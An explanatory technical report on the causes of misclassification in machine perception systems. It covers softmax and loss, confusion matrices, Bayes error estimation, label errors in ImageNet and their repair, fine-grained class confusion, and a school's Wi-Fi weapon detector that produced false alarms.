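# Why machine-learning perception systems misclassify, and what reduces the errors

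## How a perception system names what it sees, and how its errors are counted

Machine perception is the branch of artificial intelligence that identifies objects from the output of sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Car makers use it to detect pedestrians and cyclists, security companies to detect firearms, and police forces to identify people by their faces. The central component of such a system is a classifier, a model that assigns an input, such as an image, one class from a fixed list called the label set. A misclassification is the assignment of a wrong class, such as when the system reports a cyclist as a pedestrian.

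Engineers collect images that people have labelled; they don't write rules for what a bicycle looks like. A training program adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until the model's answers fit the labels. Errors can enter at any step between the sensor and the action that follows, and whether anyone could have prevented an error depends largely on where it entered.

### From the sensor to an action

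A camera on a car records a scene, such as a cyclist waiting at a junction, as an array of whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 800 by 600 pixels therefore contains 1.44 million numbers. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, calls the difference between such an array and a word like "cat" the "semantic gap". Moving the camera changes all the numbers even though the right word stays the same.

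Preprocessing software then crops the image or shrinks it to the model's input size, which can remove details that would help identify an object. A cyclist 60 pixels high is 20 pixels high after a threefold reduction, and the spokes and pedals may no longer be visible.

The model next passes the array through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger patterns such as wheels or limbs, and the result is a shorter list of numbers, the features. A final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, once for every class in the label set. That gives one raw score per class. Raw scores have no fixed scale and may be negative, so a formula named softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. With K classes and raw scores s₁ to s_K, the number for class k is

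p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)).

The Stanford course applies the formula to raw scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. Suppose that these are the scores for "cyclist", "pedestrian" and "vehicle" at the junction. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by the total gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier picks the largest, so the system wrongly reports a pedestrian, with a confidence score of 0.87. The formula does not guarantee that predictions scored 0.87 are right 87 times in 100, so engineers have to check that agreement, known as calibration, separately. The formula also has no output for "none of these". The numbers always sum to 1 over the label set, so a horse at the same junction would be labelled a cyclist, a pedestrian or a vehicle.

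Ordinary software then typically compares the confidence score with a threshold, discards reports below it, checks the rest against earlier frames or other sensors, and passes the result to the system that brakes the car or sounds the alarm. Road systems mostly use a detector, which classifies many regions of the image in this way and draws a box around each object it reports. Besides mislabeling an object, a detector can miss one or draw a box around empty background.

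### How training sets the weights

Classifier training usually measures how bad an answer is with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class. At the junction, the correct class, "cyclist", received 0.13, so the loss is −log 0.13 = 2.04. If it had received 0.87, the loss would have been 0.14. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. For this one image, the adjustment raises the cyclist score and lowers the pedestrian score. In its plain form, the loss depends only on the value for the correct class, so it doesn't reflect how harmful an error is. If "cyclist" receives 0.13, the loss is the same whether the system calls the cyclist a pedestrian or a vehicle. The loss is also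 averaged over images, so a class with eight times as many examples has roughly eight times the influence on the final weights.

### Classifying by matching images to words

Vision-language models work without a final layer built for one label set. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known early example. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each turn an input into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a shared space. Training on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs moved the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart.

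The user writes out the class names, usually inside a phrase such as "A photo of a cyclist". The text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding, and the system computes its cosine similarity to the image's embedding, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction and is at most 1. The system multiplies these similarities by a constant and puts them through the same softmax. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the text embeddings replace the final layer's weights, so a new label set needs only a new list of words. CLIP's training capped the constant at 100, and at that value a lead of 0.02 in similarity makes one class about seven times as probable as its rival.

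The wording of class names also causes errors. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, but the word "crane" fits both. Putting "A photo of a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such phrases added another 3.5.

Multimodal large language models, the kind behind current chatbots, classify an image by generating a reply to a written instruction that comes with it. The instruction can specify how the model should answer. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), the researchers told three such models to choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, to guess when uncertain and never to mention the uncertainty. A model may still answer with a name that is not on the list, and then the result depends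 on the software that reads the reply. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of testing one open model, Qwen3-VL, on the same 31,250 ImageNet photographs. The model scored 63.9% when the researchers counted every off-list reply as wrong, and 66.7% when they replaced such replies with the nearest name on the list. It scored 68.7% when they left the list out of the prompt and matched replies to it afterwards in the same way.

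### Counting the errors

The confusion matrix, the basic record of a classifier's mistakes, is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each reported class. Suppose a road classifier processes 1,000 objects: 800 vehicles, 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. It identifies every vehicle correctly but labels 30 cyclists as pedestrians and 10 pedestrians as cyclists.

| True class | Reported as vehicle | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as cyclist |
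|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (800) | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian (100) | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Cyclist (100) | 0 | 30 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The system got 960 of 1,000 right, so its accuracy is 96%. Recall is the share of true cases of a class that the system finds. It found 70 of 100 cyclists, so its recall for that class is 70%. Precision is the share of reports of a class that are right. The system reported "cyclist" 80 times and was right 70 times, so its precision for that class is 87.5%.

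For the class "cyclist", the 30 cyclists it missed are false negatives and the 10 pedestrians it reported as cyclists are false positives. Every mix-up counts twice, once for each class, so the 30 missed cyclists are also false positives for "pedestrian" and lower that class's precision to 75%.

The 96% overall accuracy comes mostly from the vehicles, which are numerous and easy to classify. Accuracy is 80% among the 200 people on the road. If the same classifier were given 100 objects of each class, its overall accuracy would drop to about 87%, because overall accuracy depends on the base rate, meaning how often each class occurs.

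Real systems show the same pattern. The model in *Classifying Bicycle Infrastructure Using On-Bike Street-Level Images* (2024) reached an average accuracy of 96.25% but confused painted bike lanes that have a buffer and those that don't 8% of the time. *YOLO-APD* (2025) describes a road detector that found every pedestrian in its test set but labeled 7% of the motorbikes as bikes. The detector also reported many vehicles and bikes where there was only background. A detector's confusion matrix records such errors in an extra row or column.

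Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026), in *ROD-Dataset*, supply a fuller example. They trained six small detectors to warn blind or distracted pedestrians of 25 kinds of obstacle. Mean recall hardly differed between the detectors, from 0.87 to 0.89. Between classes it differed enormously: averaged over the six, recall was 1.00 for dogs and fire hydrants, 0.73 for motorcycles and 0.66 for dustbins. (Some of the perfect figures rest on very few cases. The test set held 19 traffic barrels, so one miss would have cost that class five points.)

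The best measure for comparing systems depends on the harm each kind of error causes. In this application, a false positive is a needless vibration and a false negative is an obstacle that the user walks into, so Zandi and colleagues rank the detectors by recall. The detector with the best recall did not have the best precision. The reported figures hold only for a threshold of 0.25. With a lower threshold, the detectors would find more obstacles but raise more false alarms.

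### Three kinds of error

A confusion matrix records which classes a system mixes up and how often, but not why. If a system labels 30 cyclists as pedestrians, someone has to look at the images to find the causes. In 5 of them, the cyclist might be so blurred behind a parked van that the picture doesn't show whether the person is riding or walking. In another 10, the bicycle might be obvious to a person, but every current model gets it wrong. The other 15 might show cyclists from behind, a view that the training set happened to lack and that a few hundred more photographs would have covered.

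The first 5 are irreducible error, which remains for any classifier because the input does not determine the right class. The 10 are a method limit, where the input does determine the right class but the best known methods still get it wrong. The 15 are avoidable error, which a known and affordable choice of data, sensor, training, software or procedure would have prevented. Researchers have also sorted mistakes by what they look like. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), for instance, has categories for overlapping classes, closely similar classes and misleading context. These categories don't show whether a mistake was avoidable.

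An error is irreducible if no observer could name the object from the same input. The lowest error rate that any classifier could reach is called the Bayes error, and *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) gives a practical reason to estimate it: close to that limit, further improvement is not worth seeking. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineers, proposes human performance as the yardstick. In one of its examples, a speech recogniser gets 15% of its training clips wrong when even the best possible system would get 14% wrong, so it could improve by at most one percentage point on those clips. Ng calls that point "avoidable", but this report uses the word more narrowly, excluding errors that no present method can remove.

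If people can name the object in an image, the image contains enough information to identify it, but their failure to name it doesn't show that the information is missing. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, people answered 71.3% of the questions about distance thresholds correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6% correctly, on partly different sets of questions. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) shows four ImageNet photographs that every human participant got wrong and a model got right.

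Error is also "irreducible" only for a given input. A University of Arizona lecture lists sensor failure and too few measured features among the causes of a Bayes error above zero, and *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce it. No classifier can tell what the smudge behind the van is from that one photograph, but a second camera might have had a clear view, in which case whoever chose the sensors could have avoided the error. According to *Position* (2025), some researchers call error irreducible if no model of the chosen type could remove it, while others reserve the term for error that no possible model could remove. The second definition prevents errors caused by a weak model from being blamed on the image.

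An error reflects a method limit if people succeed on the input and the best current models fail. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this test with 2,876 questions, each included only if three people, working independently, all answered it correctly from the image. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% within three tries, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. Su and colleagues had removed questions that models already answered reliably, so the results show that many such errors exist but do not measure general error rates.

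*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures of 24 models by cause. On tasks where at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. This looks more like a shared limit than separate errors, although models trained on similar data could also share a gap that better data would close.

Calling an error avoidable requires the most evidence. The claim has to specify a change, the resources it takes, and a comparison in which it removed the error. Kisel and colleagues' matching of off-list replies meets this standard, because the software takes few resources and raised Qwen3-VL's score by nearly three points. "More data" usually doesn't, because it does not specify which data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the point with a simple case in which all training examples come from one condition and the question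 concerns another, about which the first carries no information. A million more examples from the first condition leave the uncertainty unchanged, while a single example from the second removes it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) likewise matches remedies to sources of error, such as a larger model when the current one is too simple, or adaptation to new conditions when they differ from those in training.

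As methods improve, errors that were method limits can become avoidable. In 2017, a forerunner of CLIP, which also chose classes by their names, classified 11.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. In 2021, CLIP reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples. Most of the forerunner's mistakes were therefore a method limit for this kind of classification in 2017, but would have been avoidable in a similar system released a few years later. Whether an error is avoidable also depends on the budget, response time and hardware available. The three open models solved between 24.0% and 42.2% of Su and colleagues' questions, while GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6%. A company that could afford the stronger model, and whose product could wait for its answer, cannot attribute the difference to a method limit. For a device that must answer within milliseconds on a small chip, much of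 the difference is still a method limit.

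## Images that do not settle the answer, and labels that are wrong

A cyclist behind a parked van may appear only as a blur. If a pedestrian can produce the same blur, every classifier will sometimes misclassify it. A larger budget would not prevent these errors, and researchers can only work out how often they happen. Measured error rates also depend on the labels that engineers grade the answers against. Many of those labels are wrong, including about 12% of those in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photographs that researchers use for testing.

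### The lowest possible error rate

Suppose that, of all the images that look exactly like this blur, 70% show a cyclist and 30% a pedestrian. A classifier does best by always answering "cyclist", and it is then wrong 30% of the time. For any input, the lowest possible error rate is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest class. The Bayes error is the average of this quantity over all the inputs that the system meets:

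Bayes error = average over x of [1 − max_c p(c | x)],

where x is an input and p(c | x) is the true probability that its class is c. A softmax value is only a model's estimate of that probability.

If 20% of a system's images are 70/30 cases like the blur and the other 80% are clear, the Bayes error is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.06. No classifier can be wrong less than 6% of the time in the long run, whatever its size or training data. A classifier that answered "cyclist" for a random 70% of the unclear images and "pedestrian" for the rest would do worse, misclassifying 42% of the unclear images and 8.4% of all images. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes a way to deliberately raise a dataset's Bayes error by altering the data, so that other people's models learn less from it.

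### Estimating the floor from disagreement

The formula requires the true probabilities, but *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) points out that engineers rarely know these in real problems. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) used votes instead. Many people label the same image, and the share who choose a class stands in for its probability. If there are two classes and 40 of 50 people say "animal", the image contributes 0.2, and the average over all images is the estimate. The calculation needs neither a classifier nor the images, so a hospital could apply it to doctors' judgements without storing any patient data.

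Ishida and colleagues collected votes for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. They sorted its ten classes into two groups, one with shirts, T-shirts, pullovers, dresses and coats, and the other with the remaining five classes. They estimated a Bayes error of 3.48% (±0.08 percentage points). A standard network got 3.85% wrong when they graded it against one randomly drawn vote per picture. By this estimate, better methods could remove less than half a percentage point of its error.

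The same method gave an impossible result on CIFAR-10, whose 10,000 test photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels and have about 50 votes each. A Vision Transformer (a common type of image model) told animals from other things with an error rate of 0.05%, which is below the estimated floor. Ishida and colleagues suspected that the model was overfitted to the test photographs, but its error stayed below the estimate on a freshly collected set. CIFAR-10's own labels go back to web searches for full-size photographs, whereas the voters saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure. Their votes therefore overstated the floor, because a model can correctly classify some tiny pictures that leave people undecided.

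Too few votes distort the estimate in the opposite direction. An image that is truly 50/50 should contribute 0.5. If only two people vote, they agree half the time and the image contributes 0; otherwise it contributes 0.5, so its average contribution is 0.25. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* proves that averaging a limited number of votes can only lower the expected estimate, and bounds the shortfall. With 50 votes per image, the shortfall on the two-class version of CIFAR-10 is at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with 56 under the earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues. But 0.28 points is more than five times the Vision Transformer's error rate, so votes alone cannot show whether a model that accurate has reached the lowest possible error rate.

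The same paper offers a correction for votes that people cast under the wrong conditions. The method, isotonic calibration, requires one trusted label per image. It sorts the images by their share of "animal" votes and gives each a new probability, fitting the trusted labels as closely as possible without ever letting the probability fall as the vote share rises. If 60% of voters say "animal" for a group of images and nearly all of them are animals, the method raises 0.6 to nearly 1, and the estimated floor drops. This works as long as the vote shares rank the images correctly, even if the shares themselves are off.

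Calibrated probabilities can still give a poor estimate of the Bayes error. If half the images show animals and every image receives a probability of 0.5, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, yet they imply a Bayes error of 50% even when every picture is clear. Since the true Bayes error of a real dataset is unknown, the researchers compared ten calibration methods by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether each estimate rose to match. Isotonic calibration ranked among the best three on five of six datasets. It handles only two classes so far, so it cannot estimate the Bayes error for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

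### How ImageNet got its labels

The way a question is asked can also lead people to give misleading answers. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators took class names from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and searched for each name on several search engines. They then showed online workers a grid of the pictures found for one class, with a description of the class, and asked them to select every picture that contained such an object. If a convincing majority selected a picture, it entered the dataset under the name used in the search.

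The workers who labeled ImageNet never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. A worker who sees a terrier under the heading "Staffordshire bull terrier" will probably select it, and would probably also select it under "American Staffordshire terrier".

Tsipras and colleagues repeated the task with 10,000 of the validation photographs, asking workers separately about ImageNet's label and about the classes that ten models had suggested for each photograph. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers approved some other label at least as often as ImageNet's. Even when they saw only one object, they often approved as many as ten classes for it. Workers settled on far fewer labels when they saw the candidates side by side and were asked for one label per object. Much of the confusion therefore came from how the task was set up, and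 better instructions would have avoided it.

The resulting labels can be faulty in several ways, as examples in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) show. Some are plainly wrong, such as "stopwatch" for a digital watch. Some are incomplete, naming only one of several objects in the picture. Others are too broad, such as "mushroom" for an agaric, which has its own class.

ImageNet also has pairs of classes that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". If the choice between two such names is random, no classifier can match the label more than half the time, however sharp the photograph. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes that none of their models could tell apart much better than chance.

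*When does dough become a bagel?* reports that 797 of the validation photographs also occur in the training set, pixel for pixel, and that every one of them has a different label there. Often both labels are right. Fuller annotations made it possible to check the labels on 331 of the training copies, and 219 of those labels matched something in the picture.

### Re-labelling the validation set

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, let workers compare up to eight candidate labels at once, drawn from the original label and the suggestions of six models. Five workers judged each picture, and a statistical method gave more weight to the reliable ones. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs, and the researchers dropped the other 3,163, for which no label survived. The new labels agreed with ImageNet's original labels on 90.0% of the photographs and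 with the two best models on about 90.5%.

Models had also learned which of several correct names the labelling process tended to choose. A photograph labelled "desktop computer" usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and ImageNet has classes for all of them. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model picking one of the correct names at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time, which raised their measured accuracy without making them better at recognising objects.

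In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues searched ten common datasets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged suspect labels, and online workers checked them. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* reports that this gave a label error rate of just over 5.8% for ImageNet's validation set. But untrained workers cannot settle every case. For example, few people can tell a kuvasz from a Great Pyrenees, both breeds of large white dog.

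### Experts review the remaining mistakes

For *When does dough become a bagel?*, five researchers examined every mistake that a model with 3 billion parameters made on 20,000 validation photographs. Experts had earlier given these photographs several labels where needed, and the model was 96.3% accurate, with 676 apparent mistakes. The panel discussed every new answer on which its members disagreed, and sometimes looked for evidence outside the picture. In one case, the model had answered "taxi" for a car whose only obvious sign of being one was its yellow paint. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of that city's taxis, and found the same car model and style of number plate.

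In 298 of the 676 cases (44%), the panel decided that the model was right, the case was unclear or the label was wrong. That raised the accuracy to 97.9% and left 378 mistakes, which the panel sorted into four categories.

| Kind of mistake | Example | Share of the 378 |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | A wall clock reported as a sundial | 64.0% |
| Naming a similar class because the object's own class is not on the list | A chinchilla reported as a hamster | 14.3% |
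| Naming something that the surroundings suggest but that is absent | A desktop computer reported on a desk that has only a monitor and mouse | 13.8% |
| Failing on an unusual example of a class | A stove reported as a hamper | 7.9% |

The panel rated 41% of these mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understands the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. One major mistake was calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The proportions were similar for a second, more accurate model. That model gave 198 answers that nobody had reviewed before, and 92 of them were correct or involved a faulty label.

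On a subset of 1,000 photographs, the two models scored 97.8% and 98.6%, and the best human labeller scored 97.4%. The human did better on objects and worse on animals and plants. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the panel reviewed only photographs that a model had apparently got wrong, so it missed cases where a model repeated a wrong label.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* replaces the panel with a program and applies it to 962 models. The program tries explanations in order, from the mildest to the most severe, and stops at the first that fits:

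1. It accepts an answer that means the same as the label or something broader. "Tusker" is right for an African elephant, but "African elephant" is not right for a tusker, which might be a boar.
2. It accepts the name of any other object that annotators have found in the picture.
3. It checks whether the answer and a correct label belong to the same one of 161 groups of easily confused classes.
4. It checks whether the picture shows something that is not on the list but resembles the answer.
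5. It checks whether the panel had marked the photograph as an unusual example.
6. It checks whether the reported class often appears alongside the correct one.

Any error left unexplained counts as a severe failure. Missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's apparent errors. After the first two steps, confusion between similar classes accounted for up to 88% of the remaining errors on animals and plants and up to 50% of those on manufactured objects. Severe failures made up a smaller share of errors in more accurate models and, at equal accuracy, in models trained on more data. Because the program assigns each error the mildest explanation that fits, it probably understates how many are severe.

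### What a complete re-annotation found

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-labelled all 50,000 photographs, including those that models seemed to get right. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes. They studied the pictures of each class, agreed on a definition, and drew a box around every object that stood out. They had to keep revising the rules as new questions came up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun.

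A third of the photographs show objects from more than one class. In 4,150, the original label matches nothing in the picture, although objects from other classes are present. Another 1,886 show no object from any of the classes. Together, these two groups make up the 12% of labels that are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues found half that rate, probably in part because their workers checked only the pictures an algorithm had flagged.

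One photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell from the viper. The annotators confirmed the error by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A classifier receives only the pixels, so even a correct label can depend on information the model never received.

The new labels changed some models' scores far more than others'. GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6% and Qwen3-VL from 71.0% to 77.0%, while EVA-02, which trained on ImageNet's own labels, went from 91.3% to 91.4%. EVA-02 may have gained so little because it often matched original labels that were wrong. It agreed with the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 photographs that show a listed object, but at most 42,570 of those labels were right. It therefore matched the wrong label on at least 1,370 photographs, about a third of the 4,150 that were wrongly labelled. ImageNet's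 creators collected the training labels in the same way, so the model had presumably learned their faults. Training on correct labels would avoid errors of this kind.

Other test sets that use ImageNet's classes have inherited the problem. Volkov and colleagues selected pictures on which GPT-5.4 and a very different model gave the same answer. That answer contradicted the new labels for 2% to 5% of such pictures on ImageNet, and the existing labels for 5% to 15% on six derived test sets. The researchers attribute the excess to wrong labels, assuming that the two models are as reliable on those sets as on ImageNet. That assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose its photographs because they fool classifiers.

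### Pictures that defeat every model

The ImageNet-Hard test set consists entirely of pictures that every tested model misclassified, however the researchers cropped them. The models may have failed on a given picture because it does not determine a single correct answer, because its label is wrong, or because all current models share a weakness.

*When does dough become a bagel?* isolated the last of these causes. It selected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models had made a major mistake. Its panel had checked the labels and considered the right answers largely unambiguous to people, so neither bad labels nor unclear pictures could explain much of the failure. Most of these errors were therefore due to method limits. The four models got 0, 9, 19 and 24 of the photographs right. Soon afterwards, a version of one of them with further training on ImageNet got 42 right.

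Mislabeled photographs also tend to be hard to classify. The ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested scored only 29% to 46% on the photographs whose original labels were wrong, even against the corrected labels. Correcting a label therefore often reveals a real model error that the wrong label had hidden.

### Repairing the labels

Checking 50,000 photographs by hand took a trained team, and ImageNet's training set has more than a million. Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm, confident learning, narrows the search for wrong labels. Engineers split the training set into parts, train a model on all but one, and use it to score the part it has not seen. They repeat this until every image has scores. They then set a threshold for each class, equal to the average score for that class among the images that carry its label.

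Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for "cyclist" and 0.6 for "pedestrian". An image labeled "cyclist" has a pedestrian score of 0.7 and a cyclist score of 0.3. It exceeds only the "pedestrian" threshold, so its label is suspect. Separate thresholds matter because a model may give lower scores for one class than another even when the labels are right. Engineers can remove the suspect images or have people check them.

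Beyer and colleagues used a simpler version on ImageNet. They removed every training image whose label contradicted the prediction of a model that had not been trained on that image, which was about 10% of the set. They then trained ResNet-50, a standard network, on the rest. After 270 passes through the data, its accuracy against their new labels was 83.7%, compared with 82.9% when trained on the full set.

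Another remedy is to let a picture have several labels. Softmax outputs must sum to 1, so raising one class's probability lowers the others. Beyer and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which turns each raw score s into a separate yes-or-no probability, so "desk" and "monitor" can both receive 0.9. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 83.9%, even though each training picture still had only one label. Adding the cleaned data raised it to 84.3%. The benefit grew with longer training. After 900 passes, the ordinary method had fallen to 81.6%, while the combination reached 84.1%.

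Accepting several labels per photograph avoids marking a model wrong for naming an object that is present but isn't the original label. It also makes the test easier, because a picture with more objects has more correct answers. Volkov and colleagues therefore also cropped the photographs so that each crop contained exactly one annotated object, and EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 77.8%. Stricter grading explains only part of the drop, because the crops also removed surroundings that help a model recognise an object.

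Merging classes removes errors caused by overlapping classes in the label list. The expert panel combined "missile" with "projectile missile", for example, and Volkov and colleagues treated "laptop" and "notebook computer" as interchangeable. When the difference between two overlapping classes matters, it is better to define them more clearly. ImageNet's annotators struggled with "rifle" and "assault rifle", but a security company that merged the two would lose a distinction it might need.

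For pictures that are truly ambiguous, engineers can train on soft labels, which record how the votes were split. With two classes and a vote share of r for "cyclist", the loss becomes

−r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p),

where p is the model's probability for "cyclist". If r is 0.7, the loss is 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 1.39 at p = 0.99, so training no longer rewards near-certainty about an unclear picture. In Ishida and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, soft labels made a classifier slightly more accurate and less overconfident. These experiments do not show how large the gain would be on photographs. Soft labels cannot lower the Bayes error in any case, though they can help a model approach it and give a score that reflects the doubt.

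### Correcting labels towards a model's own errors

Most of these repairs rely on models to find or suggest labels, so a model's errors can end up in the corrected data. A filter that removes every image whose label differs from a model's prediction also removes correctly labelled images that the model misclassifies. If few training pictures show cyclists from behind and the model misclassifies them, the filter deletes the examples needed to correct the error. Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without human review for the 25,111 validation photographs on which all the models agreed with it, so any wrong label that every model had learned to reproduce stayed in place.

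Suggestions can influence people as well. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to re-examine 2,972 difficult photographs and showed them unattributed answers from GPT-4o and other sources. The annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in about half of the disputed cases, and the model's measured accuracy on these photographs rose from 34% to 55%. Some of that rise reflects real corrections, since annotators admitted to mistakes, but some may have come from plausible suggestions that swayed annotators who were unsure. The figures don't show how much each contributed. Showing some annotators no suggestions, and others deliberately wrong ones, would measure how much suggestions change the labels.

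## Why similar classes are confused

Forster's tern and the common tern are white seabirds with black caps, and birdwatchers tell them apart by details such as the shade of the wingtips. Researchers use the term "fine-grained" for classes that differ only in such small details. Classifiers often pick the wrong species even when the photograph is sharp enough to show the difference and is correctly labeled.

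Accuracy falls quickly as classes become more similar. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested InternVL3, an open vision-language model, on multiple-choice questions about bird photographs. The model scored 99.8% when the options were as different as birds and insects, 90.8% when they were groups such as albatrosses and gulls, and 61.2% when they were species of the same genus. On yes-or-no questions about the species, it scored 62.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

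### Photographs that every model gets wrong

Some of these errors occur regardless of which model is used. In *Elusive Images*, Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2024) trained six fine-grained classification methods on photographs of aircraft, cars, fungi and birds, training each method five times from different random starting points. They counted how many of the 30 models classified each test photograph correctly. The datasets generally had a large group of photographs that all 30 models classified correctly and a smaller group that none classified correctly.

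In CUB, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, none of the 30 models matched the label on 3.8% of the test images. Wrong labels explain part of this, since all 30 models had correctly named the species in 49 mislabelled photographs. After experts corrected the labels, the share dropped to 2.7%.

Anderson and colleagues also measured how badly the models confuse each pair of classes. For every photograph of either class, they recorded the two probabilities that a model gave to those classes. This produces two clouds of points, P and Q, one for each true class. If the clouds overlap, the model can't separate the classes. The overlap measure is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence,

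SKL(P, Q) = ½ [Σ P log(P/Q) + Σ Q log(Q/P)],

which is 0 for identical clouds and grows as they move apart. It was 35.91 for the American pipit and the common tern, and 0.52 for the common tern and Forster's tern. An engineer can use such a list to decide which pairs need more photographs.

Many of the hardest pictures showed an unusual pose, a camouflaged animal or a distracting object, but others had no obvious problem. These errors may come from the training data rather than the methods. For each dataset, all 30 models learned from the same training photographs, which may have included too few birds in flight, for example.

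### Detail lost before classification

Resizing an image can discard details that distinguish similar classes. If a bird's bill is 20 pixels long in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, it is only about 2 pixels long at a model's input width of 448 pixels, too short to show any markings.

The 30 models did worse on small birds in NABirds and iCub, two collections where small birds are common. Object size made hardly any difference in most of the other datasets. Resizing therefore matters much more for some cameras than for others, and an engineer can tell whether it matters for a particular camera by checking whether errors are concentrated on small objects.

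Comparing two versions of CLIP gives an idea of how much finer detail helps. Both cut the input image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. One uses patches 32 pixels wide. The other uses patches 16 pixels wide, so it gets four times as many from the same image, with almost the same number of weights. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (2026) reports their accuracy after further training on labelled examples. The version with smaller patches was ahead by 7.1 percentage points on CUB, 8.6 on aircraft and 14.9 on NABirds, the largest gain among the five datasets. However, it needs more computation for every image.

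Finer patches don't help if resizing has already removed the detail. In that case, a detector can find the bird in the small image, and the software can cut the same region out of the original file and run the classifier again on that crop. In the example, a crop 448 pixels wide keeps the bill at its full 20 pixels. Enlarging the crop adds no information, so if a cyclist covers only 20 pixels on the sensor itself, the system needs a better lens or a second camera.

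Cropping also removes surroundings that help identify an object. If the device has time for two passes, engineers can run the classifier on both the crop and the whole frame and average the scores.

### The Wi-Fi weapon sensor in Pennsylvania

Analyzing the data again cannot recover details that the sensor never recorded. Missing detail may explain the errors of an experimental weapon detector that Hempfield Area High School switched off in 2026. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the detector, Wi-AI, uses no cameras; sensors near the entrances record how Wi-Fi signals reflect off passing students and their belongings, and software searches the reflections for patterns typical of weapons. The system kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, but its superintendent,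 Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%". Even at 95%, if the errors were false alarms, the system would flag about 50 of every 1,000 unarmed students.

A system may confuse two classes because its signal lacks the information needed to tell them apart. Common Wi-Fi frequencies, for example, have wavelengths of roughly 5 to 12 centimetres, and waves carry little information about features much smaller than their wavelength. A handgun is at most a few wavelengths long, so its outline, which makes it easy to recognise in a photograph, may barely affect the reflections. Metal affects them strongly, but a water bottle can contain as much metal as a small gun.

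This reasoning makes irreducible error plausible but doesn't establish it. Skip Smith, who heads the system's maker, CurvePoint, blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". Smith added that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment. If Smith is right, guns and bottles may produce different signals, but changes in the surroundings obscure the difference. More recordings or a narrower passage could then help the system tell them apart.

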